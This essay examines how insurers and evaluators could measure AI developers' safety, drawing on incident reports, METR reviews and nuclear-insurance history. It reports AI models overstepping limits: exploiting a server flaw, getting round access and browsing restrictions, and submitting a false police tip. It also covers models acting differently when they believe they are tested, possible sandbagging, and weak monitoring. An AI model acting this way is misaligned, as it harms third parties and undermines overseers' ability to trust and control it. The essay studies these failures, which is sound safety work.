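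Sometimes a developer leaves a safeguard off by mistake, which creates a comparison group. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on the contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. An analyst could run the filters over the stored chats and count how many they would have blocked. The count would show how often contractors touched on forbidden subjects, but contractors probably don't resemble the people the filters are meant to stop. Hardly anyone tries to build such a weapon, so an analyst could not tell from even 133 million unfiltered chats whether the filters prevent attacks.

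### Anthropic's October 2026 report

In October Anthropic reported a set of less serious failures, some involving American government websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which makes its assessment of the impact harder for outsiders to check.

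Grouping failures by behaviour helps with designing new tests. To calculate a rate, an analyst would also need the number of cases of each kind, the number of runs in which each kind could have occurred, and the dates when each case occurred and was discovered.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It sent the police a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

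Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days after the event, on the Wednesday before the report came out. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and called the delay "unacceptable". For a researcher, it is more worrying that the recipient had not noticed the false tip. Researchers usually guard against detection bias by counting only harms that outsiders would report anyway, and that method would have missed this case.

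Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. The first measure should work wherever the company applies it correctly, since a model with no connection cannot send a tip to the police. But it also makes the second measure hard to judge. If unintended actions on real websites stop during evaluations, the lack of a connection is enough to explain it, whether or not the training improved anything. The company would need separate data on each part of the change:

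| Question | Data that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Is internet access really off? | Share of evaluation runs each month in which a check finds a live connection |
| Does the monitoring work? | Share of deliberately planted violations that it flags, and how quickly |
| Did the new training change the model's behaviour? | Unintended actions per 1,000 runs on copies of real websites, for the old and new models |
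| Does the improvement carry over to real work? | Unintended actions per million tasks in internal use, based on a random sample that outsiders read |

The first row matters because the incidents disclosed in July happened in tests that were supposed to be offline.

Developers can also use planted violations to correct their counts for missed cases. Suppose monitors flag 12 real violations in a month and catch 60 of 100 planted ones. The true number of real violations is probably about 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20. If the monitors catch 90 of 100 planted violations the next month and flag 15 real ones, the estimate falls to about 17, even though the recorded number rose from 12 to 15. The method works only if the planted violations are as hard to spot as the real ones.

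A developer can also run randomised trials on its own models, which avoids the problem of having few developers to compare. For example, Anthropic could have Claude work on copies of real websites and add an instruction never to submit forms in a random half of the runs. If 1 percent of runs normally end in an unwanted submission and the instruction halves that rate, about 4,700 runs in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is a small number for a company that can search 481 million transcripts. The result would apply only to the model tested, and only if it behaves the same way on a copy as on the real site.

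### Test scores in place of losses

Trout and colleagues propose using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" to price insurance, which is appealing because a frontier developer may go years without a large claim. They compare these tests to those in cyber insurance, where a specialist may try to break into a firm's systems before an attacker does. But the scores can stand in for loss data only if systems with better scores go on to cause lower losses.

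Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a developer can't take this for granted. Its pre-release checks did not reveal that its models might behave as badly as they did in the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic later simulated the situation behind the most serious incident. Mythos 5, the model responsible, took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Mythos 5 also scored unusually badly on tests of recklessness and of biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

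The scores match the incident, but Anthropic wrote these tests after it knew what had happened, so the match is weak evidence that next year's tests will predict next year's incidents. The newer models' lower score is also hard to interpret, because they acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. A model that behaves differently when it believes it is in a test may do better or worse in the real world. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a related concern that a developer's training may simply have taught its models to do well on tests of this kind.

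Deployers have enough losses to check whether scores predict them. An insurer could give the same test to 2,400 firms' customer-service agents when it sells them cover, record the scores, and wait a year. In a hypothetical result, it might find:

| Score on the test | Deployments | Deployments with a loss | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best third | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Middle third | 800 | 16 | 2% |
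| Worst third | 800 | 24 | 3% |

A lower loss frequency among the deployments that score best on the test would be good evidence that the test predicts losses. If the true frequencies in the best and worst thirds are 1 and 3 percent, about 770 deployments in each third would give an insurer an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The insurer would have to compare agents that do similar work with similar permissions, because careful firms may both score well and give their agents less dangerous tasks.

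A safety practice can improve test scores without reducing losses, even if firms with better scores generally have lower losses. For example, a filter might halve an agent's failures on the test by removing obvious ones that staff would have caught anyway. The score would improve, but losses would stay the same. The insurer should therefore also check whether losses fall when firms add the filter, ideally by randomizing the order in which firms switch it on.

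Cyber insurance gives some reason to think that performance tests might predict losses from AI agents. Exposed login pages found in scans by Coalition and At-Bay were associated with more claims, and a scan, like a performance test, can measure a weakness directly before a loss occurs. But an exposed login page gives an attacker a way in, while an agent that gives a wrong answer in a test may never face a similar situation in its daily work. AIUC is well placed to study whether such tests predict losses, because it tests agents every quarter and sells insurance for them. It also has a commercial interest in finding that its tests do, so outsiders should be able to check the analysis.

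A test that predicts wrongful refunds at shops may be useless for predicting whether a model would help with a biological attack. The best available check on frontier developers' tests is whether they predict milder failures. A developer could publish each model's test scores before release, then report how many unintended actions per million tasks the model took in internal use. After about ten models, outsiders could see whether models with worse scores had also behaved worse. This still wouldn't establish that the scores predict catastrophes.

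### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When there are no losses to count and no proven tests, outsiders have to judge the developer's own argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains such an argument about misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would reduce the harm if it had. It is least confident about the safeguards, saying only that catastrophic harm from such hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Overall, it rated the risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web.

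METR published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

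There is good reason to give more weight to limited capability, because a model that can't carry out a long, complicated attack without making mistakes that people notice is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. Alignment training protects people only if it has changed how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, and monitoring protects them only if it can recognise a kind of misbehaviour that may never have happened before. It is easier to establish that a model can't do something than that it has good intentions, although capability tests can also mislead, since a model might deliberately underperform.

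This also limits what anyone can learn from the absence of a catastrophe so far. If models have been too weak to cause one, none would have happened whether the safeguards were excellent or useless. In that case, the past record gives no assurance that the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe once models are capable of causing one.

The review has its own weaknesses. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, although METR says that the company redacted nothing and that none of the conclusions changed. METR had much wider access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but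 thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, so the wider access did not settle whether they had.

Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Cotra thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise for anyone to verify. Publishing evidence would also help outsiders judge the evaluators, because there are no losses to check their conclusions against. Assessing developers with a common method would help too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a single assessment of the AI agents they use internally. This makes their answers easier to compare than four separate risk reports, though four developers are still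 far too few to isolate the effect of a practice.

### Two estimates of nuclear accidents

Nuclear power raised the same difficulty decades ago. American nuclear insurers reportedly expected about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in every 20,000 reactor-years, a rate 50 times lower.

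In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years. The chance of at least one accident in that time was about 71 percent at the insurers' rate, but only about 2.5 percent at the government's. The accident was therefore strong evidence that the government's rate was too low for the reactors of the day.

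This does not mean the insurers were right. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, whereas the insurers' rate implied ten or more. Worldwide, five power reactors, three of them at Fukushima, have had major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That rate, one per 4,000 reactor-years, is a tenth of the insurers' figure and five times the government's. Reactors also became safer after 1979, and the insurers may have counted smaller accidents that would still have led to claims, in which case the two estimates were of different things.

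One reason to take insurers' judgement seriously is that they would have had to pay for the accidents, so they had a financial reason to avoid a figure that was too low. But too high a figure would have justified higher premiums, so an insurer's financial incentives don't favour exactly the right answer. With so few accidents, experts could be wrong by a factor of ten for decades before anyone could show it. Neither estimate, even if correct, would have shown which safety practice at a nuclear plant reduced harm the most.

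### Would insurers make developers safer?

Some researchers think insurers could improve frontier developers' practices anyway, by inspecting them and demanding precautions. But insurance can also increase harm through moral hazard, because a firm that doesn't pay for its own accidents has less reason to prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from wider use of AI insurance, although the article says the company did not fund the research.

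Supporters of regulation by insurance point to insurers that have enforced safety codes, audited their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. Critics, as Trout recounts, point to insurers that cut prices to win customers, failed to coordinate with each other, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz emphasized these failures in 2022. In 2025, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who had both interviewed lawyers and investigators about data breaches, applied the lessons of cybersecurity to AI.

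Experience with cyber insurance mostly supports the critics who doubt that insurers would learn which practices work. Even with thousands of claims, cyber insurers still struggle to tell safer customers from riskier ones. Insurers of frontier AI developers would have much less to learn from, with six customers and no catastrophes.

Trout argues that insurers can do the most good where accidents are catastrophic and harm people other than the firm's customers. Customers already punish a company whose product fails them, but they have less reason to punish it for endangering other people. Developers are also racing for market share, and their founders may be overconfident. The argument is plausible, but this is also where insurers can learn the least from claims.

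Trout doesn't expect an ordinary insurance market to solve this, and proposes a law requiring the major developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks only. The law would also encourage a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. Developers could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut it with cheaper, laxer policies, and it could see confidential near misses from every developer it covered. In a mutual, each developer would also help pay for the others' accidents, which gives it a reason to want them to be careful. But the developers would own the insurer that inspects them, and might all prefer that it not require anything too expensive.

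The amount of insurance cover matters as much as who provides it. Trout and colleagues think that AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, and they describe a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage. If such a catastrophe had a 1 percent chance of happening each year and a new safeguard would halve that chance, the safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $5 billion would save only $25 million a year in expected claims, so it would have no financial reason to offer a larger discount. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, it would be well worth having, but the discount would pay for only a quarter of it. The insurer would also have to know that the safeguard halves the risk, and it could not learn this from claims records.

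An insurer could still make cover conditional on practices that engineers have good reason to trust, such as keeping dangerous tests offline. It could also require developers to run randomised trials of their safeguards and share the results. Developers have plenty of runs for such trials, and an insurer that covered every developer could ask each one to test the same safeguard in the same way.
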